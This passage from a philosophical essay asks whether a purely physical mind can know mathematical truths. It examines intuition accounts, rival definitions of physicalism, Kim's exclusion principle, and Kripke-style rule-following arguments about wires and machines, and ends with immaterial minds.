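In *Grasping the Third Realm*, John Bengson asks how we can know some things just by thinking about them, for example that the ratio of 2 to 6 equals the ratio of 1 to 3. His answer is similar to Chudnoff's. He argues that a successful intuition is partly made up of the fact it is about, so it is no accident that the intuition is correct.

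If this account is true, an intuition that contained a fact could not have occurred without that fact, whereas the pill could make someone just as certain of a falsehood. If a purely physical mind can have such intuitions, the explanatory isolation premise would also be false, because the fact would be part of why the person believes it. The account applies beyond small numbers and things that people can count.

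But it assumes that some intuitions contain the facts they are about, and we need a way to tell which ones. Frege's principle about sets seemed obvious too, but it was false, so the intuition that it was true can't have contained a fact. The philosophers Luzon and Werner ask what distinguishes intuitions that contain a fact from those that don't. For perception, the natural answer is that the tree causes the experience when we see it but not when we hallucinate it. If sets cause nothing, we can't give that answer for intuitions about them.

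Witmer, in *Chudnoff on the Awareness of Abstract Objects*, makes this worry more definite. He describes a woman, Amy, whose visual experiences are as vivid as ours, but who lives in a world where events inside the nervous system produce them all and the surroundings play no part. She has an experience of a brown dog in front of her, and by luck there is one. She clearly doesn't know that the dog is there. Witmer then adds that this experience, by its very nature, could only have occurred with a brown dog there. He thinks she still doesn't know. The experience has the same causes and feels the same to her as before, and it is hard to see how a fact about its nature could make up for what was missing.

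Chudnoff can reply that he never claimed this sort of connection is always enough for awareness, as Witmer acknowledges. He might also say that Amy's experience just comes to her, while somebody who pictures the four rectangles can see how they leave a hole. That difference is real, but then the picturing seems to explain much of the awareness, and we can describe the picturing in Morton's way. You try to cover the square with the rectangles, and you can't do it unless *a* and *b* are equal. It isn't clear what we add by saying that the function is part of your experience.

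Another question is whether a mind with such intuitions would be purely physical. Chudnoff says his account treats people as parts of the natural world "with no supernatural abilities". An opponent could answer that a mental state partly made up of an abstract object isn't wholly physical. Chudnoff's comparison with bicycles suggests a reply. He accepts that the property of being a wheel is part of what makes up a bicycle, because we have to mention it to say how the parts are arranged. If properties are abstract objects, then bicycles are also partly made up of something abstract, and nobody would deny that they are physical.

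## What makes a mind purely physical

Perhaps a mind that responds to mathematical facts could be physical in the same relaxed sense as Chudnoff's bicycle. But the isolation premise is about *purely* physical minds, and that phrase could mean at least five things:

- Parts: the mind has only physical parts.
- Causes: its states have only physical causes.
- Supervenience: its states supervene on physical states, so there can be no mental difference without a physical one.
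- Identity: its states are identical with physical states.
- Explanation: physical facts alone fully explain its states.

Only the explanation reading keeps mathematical facts out, and it does so by definition.

### Parts and causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on physicalism calls the view that every particular thing is a physical thing "token physicalism". Even property dualists can accept it, since they think people are physical objects with some non-physical properties. So a list of someone's parts tells us little about her mind, and even less about what explains her beliefs. The domino computer is made only of dominoes. That would still be true if the fact that 641 is prime helped to explain why its alarm stays up, because the fact isn't one of the parts. (An intuition partly made up of an abstract object might be an exception, but calculation and proof don't require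 anything like that.)

The causal reading is slightly stronger than causal closure, which lets an event have a non-physical cause as well as a sufficient physical one. Tiehen (2018), in *Physicalism*, sets out two of David Papineau's arguments for closure. One is that a cause has to change the energy, momentum or some other conserved quantity of the thing it acts on, and non-physical things have none of these to pass on. The other, from physiology, is that if non-physical minds interfered with matter anywhere, it would be in human bodies, and biologists have found no sign of it there.

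Both arguments are disputed. Barbara Montero denies that the conservation laws bear on mental causation, and Tiehen thinks that our reasons for accepting closure depend on prior reasons for accepting physicalism. But even if both arguments succeed, they only limit what can be a cause. *An Investigation into the Nature of Mathematical Objects* (Dickson 2023) allows that mathematical facts might constrain what happens without causing it. If they do, a mind with only physical causes could still depend on them.

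### Why supervenience can't exclude mathematics

Supervenience looks more promising, because if it holds, the physical facts settle all the mental ones. But it doesn't follow that mathematical facts have no part in settling what anyone believes.

Let *P* be everything physical about our world, *N* the fact that 641 is prime, and *M* the fact that a certain child believes it is. Suppose that *P* and *N* together determine *M*. Any possible world that matches ours in *P* also matches it in *N*, because 641 is prime in every possible world, so it matches ours in *M* too. Therefore *P* alone determines *M*, and the child's belief supervenes on the physical, even though we began by supposing that *N* helped to determine it.

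The same reasoning works for any necessary truth. If God exists necessarily, then God's existence also supervenes on the physical, since no two worlds differ in whether God exists. Physicalists presumably didn't want a definition that allowed this. Frank Jackson's definition considers only worlds that copy ours physically and contain nothing more than they have to. This rules out ghosts, because such a copy could leave them out, but it doesn't rule out numbers, which every copy must contain if they exist necessarily.

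Many philosophers now think that supervenience is too weak to define physicalism, and not only because of mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. Any world that contains Socrates also contains the set, yet the set is a very different sort of thing from a man. Likewise, a dualist could accept supervenience and still reject physicalism by holding that brain states necessarily bring about mental states that are wholly distinct from them.

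Supervenience doesn't help show that mathematics *does* explain beliefs, either, because a fact can be certain to accompany an explanation without being part of it. *The Argument from Reason and the Dual Process Reply* (Moore 2022) gives the example of Imelda, who has two dollars to spend on apples and buys four because they cost fifty cents each. Their price guarantees that each apple costs less than sixty million dollars, but that fact doesn't explain why she buys four.

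### Identity

If the child's belief is identical with a state of her brain, the fact that it is physical doesn't rule out a mathematical explanation. A soap film is physical too, and if Pincock is right, its angles depend on a fact about minimal surfaces. The identity makes the isolation premise slightly harder to defend, because anyone who accepts that some physical events have mathematical explanations can't exempt beliefs by saying that they belong to a separate realm.

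Many physicalists consider identity too strict, because creatures with very different bodies, such as humans and Martians with green slime in their heads, might share the belief that 641 is prime. Andrew Melnyk therefore requires only that physical states *realise* mental ones. A mousetrap, for example, is something that catches mice, and a spring and a metal bar can realise one by doing that job. According to Tiehen, Melnyk exempts things that exist necessarily and cause nothing, such as numbers, from the claim that everything is physical or has a physical realiser. This kind of physicalism allows mathematical facts to be non-physical and leaves open whether they explain anything.

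Other philosophers appeal to grounding and say that every entity is either physical or grounded in physical entities. Unless numbers are exempt, this implies that they are physical or have physical grounds if they exist, which hardly any platonist would accept. Exempting them leaves open what they might explain.

### What counts as physical

The natural way to define "physical" is to count a thing as physical if it appears in the theories of physics, as mass and charge do. Hempel pointed out that this definition leads to a dilemma. If we mean today's physics, then physicalism is probably false, because today's physics is incomplete. For instance, physicists haven't yet combined general relativity with quantum mechanics. If we mean future physics, nobody knows what it will contain. It might even treat minds as basic, and then physicalism would be true by this definition, though most physicalists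 would consider it refuted.

Melnyk accepts the first option and ties physicalism to current physics. Others think we know enough about an ideal physics for the second option to be meaningful. Bas van Fraassen treats physicalism as an attitude rather than a claim that could be true or false. Tim Crane and D. H. Mellor conclude that there is no interesting thesis here.

The definition has another problem when used in the isolation premise. Physicists refer to numbers and functions in their theories at least as often as they refer to charge. If that is enough to make something physical, then numbers are physical, and it is hard to see why facts about them could not affect a physical mind. An opponent of naturalism can answer that physicists only use numbers to describe other things. This is plausible, but it is one side of the dispute about cicadas and bridges.

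Papineau and others prefer to define the physical as whatever isn't mental. This avoids having to guess what physicists will discover, but Tiehen raises two difficulties for the simplest version. First, it makes the claim that a mental state is a physical state contradictory. That claim may be false, but it surely isn't nonsense. Second, it counts anything non-mental as physical, including the special moral properties that some philosophers believe in. Numbers would also be physical, at least if platonists are right that they don't depend on minds.

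Jessica Wilson's version avoids the contradiction by excluding only what is *fundamentally* mental. A brain state can then be both physical and mental, as long as its mental side isn't a basic part of the world. This seems to capture much of what physicalists care about. But the fact that 641 is prime isn't fundamentally mental, so a mind could respond to it without breaking Wilson's rule.

We could also define the physical as whatever we need for a complete account of ordinary objects like tables and rocks. On that definition, mathematics is non-physical only if we can give a complete account of a rock without it.

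### Explained by physical facts alone

If, by definition, physical facts alone fully explain what a purely physical mind believes, and mathematical facts aren't physical, then mathematical facts explain nothing that such a mind believes, and the isolation premise is trivially true. But the argument against naturalism also needs the premise that human minds are purely physical if naturalism is true, and this definition makes that premise much harder to accept. Someone can believe that brains are made of atoms and have only physical causes without accepting that only physical facts explain what brains do.

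Koons takes materialism to include the stronger claim that "all genuine explanation is bottom-up". Van Dyk adopts this condition but applies it only to microphysicalists, who think that the smallest physical things determine everything else. He thinks a physicalist can still believe that large things sometimes act on small ones. He adds that microphysicalists can explain what a furnace does by mentioning what its owner wants, as long as an explanation in terms of particles is also available in principle.

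The claim that every event has a complete physical explanation, which Moore calls physical explanatory completeness, is different from the claim that *only* physical facts explain anything. Many naturalists will accept the first claim, but the isolation premise requires the second, unless a complete physical explanation somehow rules out all others.

Raven (2024), in *What physicalism could be*, gives physicalists a reason not to require that everything be explained only in physical terms. Suppose that a certain brain state makes it the case that a woman believes it is raining. To state that connection, we have to mention her belief as well as her brain. Under that requirement, then, physicalists couldn't explain how the mental depends on the physical. Raven therefore applies the requirement only to "circumstantial" facts, which are based in the world's circumstances. Other facts can refer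 to the non-physical. The fact that 641 is prime is presumably one of these, since no circumstances make it so.

It is also unclear whether *anything* is purely physical on the explanation reading. Without air resistance, a stone takes twice as long to fall 80 metres as to fall 20, because the distance it falls is proportional to the square of the time, and the square root of 4 is 2. Gravity is physical, but that fact about square roots doesn't seem to be.

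If the fact about 4 is part of the explanation of how a stone falls, then physical facts alone don't fully explain the fall, so even the stone isn't purely physical. Showing that minds aren't purely physical either would then be no threat to naturalism. If the fact is only a convenient way of describing the fall, the stone may be purely physical. But then an opponent of naturalism has to show that mathematics is also only a convenience when we explain a child's long division, and the definition of "purely physical" doesn't help with that.

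### Schneider's argument against physicalism

Schneider's *Idealism, or Something Near Enough* argues that mathematics threatens physicalism even if we set aside how we know mathematical facts. A cappuccino is warm and bitter because of its atoms, and the atoms are as they are because of their particles. A physicist may say that a particle is a ripple in a quantum field, or perhaps the vibration of a string, and will explain either one mathematically. Physicalists say that everything depends on fundamental physical entities, but mathematics seems to make these entities the kinds of things they are.

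Schneider's main assumption is that whatever makes something the kind of thing it is belongs to its nature, unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise. So if mathematical objects are abstract, the physical base seems to be at least partly abstract too. Schneider thinks mathematics only describes the universe, but she doubts physicalists can explain why this is so without giving up something they need.

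They might say that mathematics is a useful fiction. Schneider replies that this makes their account circular, because they would explain minds in terms of particles, and the nature of particles in terms of a story that human minds made up. They might instead follow Field and replace numbers with points and regions of spacetime. But according to string theory and loop quantum gravity, two leading attempts to unite general relativity with quantum mechanics, spacetime isn't fundamental. If it emerges from strings or something else, it can hardly determine the nature of those things. Schneider allows that physicists may yet clarify how spacetime emerges.

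She also doesn't think Mill's view of arithmetic would help. If "2 + 2 = 4" is about things like pebbles, we can't use it to explain the nature of the particles that pebbles are made of. If it is about the particles, we would be using the particles to explain their own nature.

That leaves platonism. A platonist physicalist believes in two realms, one abstract and one concrete, and so can't claim that physicalism is simpler than dualism. It is also hard to see how physical things could cause anything if abstract objects are part of their nature. Schneider concludes that some alternatives to physicalism are more defensible. She favours panprotopsychism, the view that the fundamental things in physics aren't conscious but have properties that are precursors of consciousness.

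In *Platonistic Physicalism without Tears*, Witmer (2017) accepts that the physical base is partly abstract but denies that this is a serious problem for physicalism. This seems right if physicalism is a view about concrete things. Its supporters wanted to show that minds are nothing over and above what rocks are made of, and that could be true whatever rocks turn out to be made of, as long as they aren't made of anything mental.

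A critic could also reject the step from describing a thing to stating its nature. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so neither number is part of what its temperature is. Schneider could answer that some numbers don't depend on our units, such as the ratio of a proton's mass to an electron's, which is about 1,836 in any unit. But even this number may only describe a relation between two masses, as a number describes how many times longer one stick is than another.

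Balaguer replied to her about fictionalism in *Why Mathematical Fictionalism Isn't Psychologistic* (2017). The charge of circularity does seem too hasty. Mountains had their heights before people invented the metre. A fictionalist can likewise say that we made up the numbers, but that particles were the way they are long before we used numbers to describe them.

Goff (2017), in *Is it a Problem that Physics is Mathematical?*, agrees that physicalists should be worried, but for a different reason, which goes back to the mathematician Max Newman. Suppose I tell you only that a box contains three things, and that some relation holds between the first and the second and between the second and the third, but not between the first and the third. Any three things fit this description, because we can always pair them up in that way, so you have learned only how many things are in the box. Similarly,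 if physicists described only mathematical structure, they would tell us almost nothing about what the world contains.

Goff accepts that physicalists can avoid this by pointing out that physicists also describe causes and laws. But then we know each thing only by what it does to other things, and we know those only by what they do. He argues that this leads to a vicious regress or circle. Perhaps it does, but that would show that physics leaves out what concrete things are like in themselves, not that numbers can't affect them.

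An opponent of naturalism who wants to use the argument from mathematical knowledge should be wary of borrowing Schneider's argument against physicalism. If her argument works, it also gives us reason to doubt the isolation premise. If mathematical objects are part of what makes particles what they are, they are part of what makes neurons what they are too, and it would be strange to add that mathematical facts have no bearing on anything a brain does.

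### The exclusion argument

Another argument for the view that mathematical facts explain nothing in a physical mind starts from the physical causes of belief. When the child finishes her nine divisions, light from the pencil marks reaches her eyes, her neurons fire, and she comes to believe that 641 is prime. If these causes are enough to produce her belief, the fact that 641 is prime may seem to add nothing to the explanation.

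The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this style of argument famous in discussions of the mind. Under his principle of causal exclusion, an event can't have more than one sufficient cause at a time, except in special cases such as a barn that burns down because lightning strikes it just as someone drops a match in the hay. Kim used the principle against philosophers who think that mental states depend on brain states but aren't identical to them. If the brain state is enough to make an arm move, he argued, the mental state doesn't cause the movement.

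This principle applies only to causes, so it does not rule out a mathematical fact that explains a belief without causing it. But in the late 1980s Kim had also proposed a principle of explanatory exclusion, under which no event can have two complete explanations that are independent of each other.

Supporters of the argument from reason use both principles against naturalists. Many naturalists answer with what Moore calls the dual process reply, that physical processes and good reasons can both produce the same belief. Van Inwagen gives the example of Phoebe, who believes that C. S. Lewis fought in the First World War. The state of the universe billions of years ago caused this belief, and so did her beliefs that Lewis's autobiography says so and that autobiographies are trustworthy about things that would be easy to check.

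Moore argues that this reply fails however naturalists develop it. Suppose they say that Phoebe's reasons just *are* states of her brain. Moore thinks that a brain state has its effects because of its electrical and chemical properties, not because it is a good reason, just as a green pear tips a scale because of its weight, not its colour. Suppose instead that her reasons are distinct from her brain states but depend on them. Then, by Kim's principle, they have no effects. Similarly, the bang of a gun doesn't make the hole in the wall, even though there would have been no hole without the bang.

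Moore adds that if the brain process had stayed the same but the person's reasons had been replaced with the belief that mice like cheese, the person would still have reached the same conclusion. Physicalists hold that the brain state guarantees the reasons, so for them this is a counterpossible, a conditional whose antecedent is impossible. Counterpossibles have the drawback that the result depends on what we choose to keep the same. A physicalist could equally say that if the reasons had been different, the brain process would have been different too.

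David Kyle Johnson, a defender of the dual process reply, points to computers as physical things that reason. Moore answers that a computer's hardware isn't a complete cause of its output, because software and users keep influencing it, and that people had to design the computer. The point about design is fair, but the one about software is weak, because a running program is a pattern of electrical charges in the computer's memory, so its influence is already part of what the hardware does.

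### Whether complete explanations leave room for others

Naturalists can also say that Phoebe's belief has two explanations, one in terms of her neurons and one in terms of her reasons, without claiming that it has two causes. Johnson observes that Kim's principle allows this because it excludes only *independent* explanations, and her reasons depend on her brain.

Moore responds by strengthening the principle so that no event can have more than one complete explanation, whether or not a second one would be independent. Kim eventually stopped allowing dependent causes, and Moore thinks we should treat explanations the same way. If an event already has a complete explanation, we don't need another, and we should prefer to do without what we don't need. For example, a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red things, pecks at a triangle because it is red. The triangle is also red-or-infrared,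 but it would be silly to add this as a second explanation.

It would indeed be silly, but perhaps not because the first explanation is complete. In 1992, Stephen Yablo used the same pigeon to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. Suppose the triangle is scarlet. Its being scarlet is enough to make Sophie peck, so on the strengthened principle we could leave out the fact that it is red. But her trainer taught her to look for red, and she would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. "Because it is red" is therefore the better explanation, even though the triangle's being scarlet was sufficient.

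Moore also accepts that we *can* explain an event in many ways, a point that Steinvör Árnadóttir and Tim Crane have pressed against exclusion arguments. Moore claims only that the additional explanations are unnecessary. This weakens the argument considerably, because something we can leave out of an explanation may still have contributed to what happened. For example, we could explain why a window broke by describing the motion of every atom in the rock that broke it, without mentioning the rock itself.

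Moore objects that a second explanation isn't enough for knowledge, because a person's reasons have to *cause* her belief. A juror who has heard strong evidence that a man is innocent, but believes it because of a horoscope, doesn't know that he is innocent. Moore may be right about reasons, but the child's reasons for thinking that 641 is prime are her beliefs about the nine remainders, and those can cause her conclusion even if no number causes anything. If physicalists can't explain how reasons cause beliefs, they have a problem with all reasoning, not just mathematical reasoning.

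Phoebe's reasons depend on her brain, so Kim's original principle allows explanations that cite them. The principle doesn't rule out citing the fact that 641 is prime either. That fact doesn't depend on anyone's brain, which might seem to help the opponent of naturalism, but it isn't a *complete* explanation of the child's belief, since it leaves out whether she ever tried to divide 641 by anything. If it explains her belief at all, it does so together with her divisions, as part of a single explanation, and Kim's principle is about rival explanations.

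The opponent can reply, correctly in one sense, that the physical part was already enough by itself. But as we saw with supervenience, if physical facts together with a necessary truth are enough for something, the physical facts are enough without it. This holds whether or not the necessary truth explains anything, so the opponent needs some other way to show that the fact about 641 explains nothing.

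Two explanations don't compete if they answer different questions. When a child checks whether 641 is prime and writes "prime" at the bottom of the page, a neurologist might ask why her hand moved when it did. The answer involves nerve signals, not the number 641. Her teacher might ask why every pupil who worked carefully wrote the same thing, although no two of them had quite the same brain activity.

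An opponent could say that a separate neurological explanation for each of the thirty pupils is enough, and that their agreement also has a physical explanation, since they all learned the same method from the same teacher. That might be enough for one class. But a class in another country that has never heard of long division could also conclude that 641 is prime, by trying and failing to arrange 641 counters into a rectangle, as with the dominoes. Platonists and Field will still disagree about whether a fact about a number or a fact about counters explains why the two classes agree, but neither fact is about anyone's neurons.

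## Whether a physical system can have definite mathematical thoughts

So far we have assumed that the child with her nine remainders and the domino computer were both dividing. Some philosophers deny that anything purely physical ever divides, adds or follows any other mathematical rule. If they are right, a purely physical mind would have no definite mathematical thoughts, and we needn't ask whether mathematical facts can affect them.

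### A wire that passes on pulses

Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, defends this view with the computer scientist Edward Stabler's example of a wire. If we send three pulses of voltage into one end, three come out at the other. Stabler says that the wire computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it is given. Ramos-Díaz supposes that the wire can carry at most ten pulses in a row, and that nothing comes out if we send in more. He then describes a rival function, "quidentity", which returns every number up to ten unchanged and returns 0 for every larger number.

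| Pulses in | Identity | Quidentity | Pulses out of the wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 0 | none |

Someone who thinks the wire computes identity will say that it breaks down at eleven. On another planet, where everyone uses quidentity, engineers might say the same wire computes quidentity very well. A physicist can explain why it stops conducting, perhaps because it overheats, but that doesn't settle whether stopping is a failure. Similarly, whether a thin wire that melts when the current rises has failed depends on whether somebody wanted a cable or a fuse.

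We can't conclude that the wire computes quidentity just because that column matches what comes out. The output also matches a third function, which agrees with quidentity up to some number of pulses too large for anyone to send before the wire crumbles, and gives 7 after that. Every physical device wears out eventually, whereas these functions have a value for every whole number. So there will always be different functions that agree on every case a device can handle.

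Ramos-Díaz's argument has four premises:

1. Physical mechanisms realise logical or mathematical rules. (He assumes this in order to refute physicalism.)
2. If a physical mechanism realises such a rule, it does so solely in virtue of its physical properties.
3. Nothing can realise incompatible rules at the same time and in the same respect.
4. Physical properties alone cannot exclude incompatible rules from being realised at the same time and in the same respect.

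He infers from 2 and 4 that if physical mechanisms realise rules at all, they realise incompatible ones, which contradicts 3. He concludes that physical mechanisms don't realise rules solely in virtue of their physical properties. But people follow definite rules when they do mathematics, so he thinks human minds can't be wholly physical.

The inference from 2 and 4 needs a strong reading of 4. Even if nothing physical rules out quidentity, it doesn't follow that the wire realises it. Ramos-Díaz must claim that any physical facts that made the wire an identity device would equally make it a quidentity device. Most replies to him are attempts to find physical facts that favour one rule.

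He also considers two ways a physicalist could concede the point. She could say that the wire follows both rules, but then it both should and shouldn't put out eleven pulses when eleven go in. Or she could say that there are no rules. He answers that anyone who infers this from an argument relies on the rules of logic.

### Kripke and Ross

The argument goes back to a 1982 book on Wittgenstein by the American philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. All her past answers fit both functions, but if she meant quus, she should have answered 5 this time. If she remembers telling herself that she meant plus, the sceptic asks what she meant by "plus" when she said it.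 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke was setting out Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, and didn't endorse it.

Kripke spoke for himself in "Lessons on Functionalism and Automata", a lecture that the Saul Kripke Center's *Archive* dates to 23 August 1984. Burgess (2016) explains it from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism*. Kripke was criticizing functionalism, one version of which compares mental states to the states of a computer program that could run on many kinds of hardware. He pointed out that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length but can't multiply them. (To add, it only has to remember whether to carry a one.) Programs that assume unlimited memory avoid this limit, but no real machine runs them perfectly.

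What makes a machine one that multiplies and not one that "nultiplies"? Burgess defines nultiplication as giving the product of numbers below *N*, and 0 otherwise, where *N* is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe. Physics alone can't justify the answer that the machine would always multiply if it didn't malfunction, because to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and physics doesn't describe what anything is supposed to do. With a calculator, we can ask its designers. No human designed the brain, and Burgess remarks that if God did, we would still need to be told what he intended.

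James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, uses Kripke's example against materialism, arguing that some thinking is definite in a way that no physical process can be. When he adds 11 and 11, he is doing something that would have given 44 if he had started with 22 and 22. In this sense a single act of adding settles the right answer for every other pair of numbers. Kripke's sceptic says there is no fact about whether a machine adds. Ross thinks the machine "adds the way puppets walk", and that it is therefore a fact that it doesn't add.

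A materialist could reply that people only simulate addition too. Ross answers that to deny that we add, we must already have a definite idea of what adding is. This is a good reason to believe that we have definite thoughts, but many physicalists already believe that. It is harder to show that a brain couldn't have them.

(J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose use Gödel's theorem to argue that people can prove truths that any given machine can't, whereas Kripke, Ross and Ramos-Díaz ask what could make it true that a machine is doing mathematics at all.)

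### Normal operation and counterfactual behaviour

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied to Kripke that the usual account of computing needs only a minor addition to avoid these problems. On his account, a device computes a function if physical laws guarantee that it would give the right outputs if it operated normally for long enough. For example, although the wire stops at ten, a stronger one would have continued.

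Ramos-Díaz thinks this is circular. If the wire is a quidentity device, then it is operating normally when it stays silent after eleven pulses. He credits the objection to Jeff Buechner, who argues in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) that we can't say which function a machine computes without idealising its behaviour, which requires already knowing the function.

A physicalist can try to avoid the circle by leaving out the word "normal". Perhaps the wire would pass on eleven pulses if kept below a certain temperature. That is an ordinary physical fact, and we can state it without mentioning any function. But then we need a reason to judge the wire by what it does when cool. Ramos-Díaz adds that a rule determines what *would be correct* in new cases, not just what a device would do. We say that an accountant who forgets to carry whenever she is tired is adding badly, not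 that she is following some other rule perfectly.

He seems to be right about the wire. Brains are harder to judge, because they do much more. If the accountant writes that 68 + 57 is 115, she may check the sum later, cross out her answer and write 125. The wire does nothing like this. A physicalist can say that the way she checks and corrects her work is what makes it true that she was adding, and this doesn't require anyone else to say what she is for. The sceptic will answer that she can only ever check finitely many sums. That is true, but it leaves much less undetermined about what she is doing than about what the wire is doing.

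### Supervenience

If the rule a device follows supervenes on its physical properties, then two physically identical wires must follow the same rule. Ramos-Díaz imagines taking the wire to the planet where people use quidentity. Nothing inside it changes, but the people there say it follows a different rule from the one we thought it followed. A physicalist may reply that its rule can't have changed, because nothing physical has. Ramos-Díaz objects that this reply assumes supervenience, the claim in dispute.

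But the example shows only that people can describe one wire in two ways. Ramos-Díaz holds that the wire, considered on its own, follows neither rule. That would be true on both planets, so there would be no difference for supervenience to explain. If the users' intentions give the wire a rule, then the difference is in the users, and a physicalist will say that they differ physically. Ramos-Díaz replies that physical intentions would also need someone to interpret them, and so on without end unless we reach a mind that isn't wholly physical. This reply is convincing only if brains need interpreters in the way wires do.

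### Natural functions

David Lewis and his followers held that some distinctions are natural, meaning that they belong to the world and not just to our way of describing it. If addition is more natural than quaddition, that could explain why we mean addition even though our answers fit both. Burgess compares this to cutting a diamond, which a few taps can split cleanly because the planes along which it splits are already there.

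Kripke discussed the similar idea that we mean the simplest function that fits our answers. He objected that nobody had worked out how to measure simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. The second objection doesn't apply to Lewis, whose natural distinctions don't depend on human beings. Burgess can answer Lewis only with an "incredulous stare", and asks whether Kripke could do better.

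One difficulty is that naturalness has to be weighed against fit. Identity looks more natural than quidentity, but quidentity is a better fit for what the wire does. Another is that the naturalness of addition isn't a physical property of anyone's brain, so a naturalist who gives this reply has to reject Ramos-Díaz's second premise, that a physical thing follows a rule solely in virtue of its physical properties.

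That may cost less than it seems to. If addition is necessarily more natural than quaddition, then what a woman means by "plus" can still supervene on the physical, for the same reason that adding the fact about 641 made no difference to supervenience. The reply also puts pressure on the explanatory isolation premise, because a fact about functions would help to settle *which* belief she has when she believes that 68 + 57 = 125. (This isn't quite the same as explaining why she has it.)

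### Evolution and learning

Perhaps the brain's history settles which rule it follows. Burgess objects that evolution has no purposes. Hearts pump blood, and animals with good circulation tend to survive, but on this view a heart isn't *for* pumping without a designer. Many philosophers of biology say instead that hearts are for pumping, in the sense that we have them because our ancestors' hearts pumped.

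In 1990 Ruth Millikan applied this idea to Kripke's problem, using hoverflies as an example. A male chasing a female turns by an amount that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. We could invent a rival rule that matches every past chase. Millikan argues that only the ordinary rule explains how earlier males caught females, so it is the one hoverflies evolved to follow.

Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, uses an example from Hilary Putnam to cast doubt on such explanations. Suppose dogs evolved a brain state that helps them get meat. A vegetable protein that looked, smelled and tasted the same would satisfy and nourish them just as well, so nothing in their evolution seems to make the state represent meat rather than anything edible with those qualities. Explanations of arithmetical thought face a similar problem, since our ancestors' survival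 didn't depend on adding fifty-digit numbers.

The way a person learns addition does more to settle which rule she follows. A child learns the hundred sums of two single digits, learns to carry, and then repeats the same few steps in every column. Nobody tells her to do something different when she reaches 57, or the fiftieth column, and a child who did so would be following an instruction the others don't have. The sceptic can still ask what makes the steps in later columns "the same", but the remaining rival rules differ from addition only on sums too long for anyone to write out.

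Such a remote difference may not matter. Every rival that agrees with ordinary arithmetic on small numbers gives the same nine remainders for 641, so the child's belief is true whichever of them she is using. But the difference can matter for Euclid's theorem. If "multiply" in his proof meant *nultiply* and the list of primes contained one larger than *N*, the product would be 0. Adding 1 would give 1, which has no prime divisor, so the proof would fail. A naturalist who accepts a little indefiniteness can therefore still say the child knows that 641 is prime, but has more to explain about the student who follows Euclid's proof. Ross would reject even the claim about the child, because he holds that someone whose thinking doesn't settle every case isn't adding at all.

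### Finite immaterial minds

Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic mental state, which we can't explain in terms of anything else. He called this desperate, and objected that the state would have to be "a finite object, contained in our finite minds". His objection doesn't depend on minds being physical. A soul that has existed for seventy years has also done only finitely many sums, and we can ask what makes them additions and not quadditions.

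Ramos-Díaz replies that people can tell incompatible rules apart without working through every case, and that no purely physical thing can. People can do this, so if they are purely physical, some purely physical things can do it too. Ramos-Díaz therefore can't simply assume that none can.

Feser answers that a concept, unlike a word, has no nature apart from its meaning. The word "plus" would still be a mark on paper if it meant nothing, so we can always ask what gives it its meaning. On Feser's view, the sceptic can't raise that question about a concept. This is a version of non-reductionism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* lists as one of the two most widely discussed direct answers to Kripke's sceptic. The other is that a speaker's dispositions fix what she means.

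It is unclear why only an immaterial mind could have basic meanings. Peter Dillard, a critic of Ross, compares adding with mitosis, in which a dividing cell passes on copies of its chromosomes. He invents "schmitosis", which is identical to mitosis until some enormous number of divisions, after which the new cells get a different set of chromosomes. The smaller physical facts may not determine which process a cell is undergoing. But if it is undergoing mitosis, Dillard says, that is still a physical process, even though we can't reduce it to those smaller facts.

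Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, is willing to accept this about cells. He objects that mitosis doesn't mean anything, whereas Ross's argument is about the definite meaning of thoughts. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain why a feature we can't reduce to smaller physical facts could be physical in a cell but not in a brain.

Dillard also suggests that a naturalist could adopt a weaker standard, on which a woman is adding as long as her answers don't strike other people as bizarre. Feser makes the good reply that beginners in logic often find valid arguments bizarre, such as "Either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 isn't 5; therefore the sky is blue." And if words need interpreting, so do the puzzled looks that are supposed to show that people find an answer bizarre.

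### From mathematical thought to mathematical knowledge

If Ramos-Díaz's argument succeeds, an opponent of naturalism doesn't need the link premise to show that human minds aren't purely physical. The isolation premise would be true, but only trivially, because a purely physical mind would have no definite mathematical beliefs to explain. To conclude that naturalism is false, the opponent would still need the premise that naturalism makes minds purely physical. Ramos-Díaz directs his argument only at naturalists who are physicalists.

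His argument also depends little on whether people's mathematical beliefs are correct. A child who makes a mistake in division and concludes that 641 is divisible by 7 still has a definite mathematical thought, so if thinking that 641 is prime requires an immaterial mind, her mistaken thought does too.

If the argument fails because a child's training settles which rule she follows, then a purely physical mind can believe that 641 is prime. We would still have to ask whether the fact that 641 is prime helps explain why she believes it.

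## Whether an immaterial mind or God would explain mathematical knowledge better

Even if naturalists never explain how a brain comes to have true beliefs about numbers, this would count heavily against naturalism only if some rival view did better. If every view of the mind has the same difficulty, the problem probably lies in an assumption they share, such as that numbers are abstract.

### Souls and the Forms

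The most direct rival is the view that people have immaterial minds, or souls. But if numbers cause nothing, they don't cause changes in souls either. Field's woman in Ohio, who is nearly always right about what a family in Lisbon has for breakfast, would be just as puzzling if we learned that she had a soul, because we would still want to know how her soul got the information.

When we call a mind immaterial, we say what it isn't made of but don't explain how it works. A soul could also go wrong in the same ways as a brain. For example, if a demon drew digits from a hat and planted the matching conviction in a woman's soul, she would know no more than the hotel guest who swallowed the pill.

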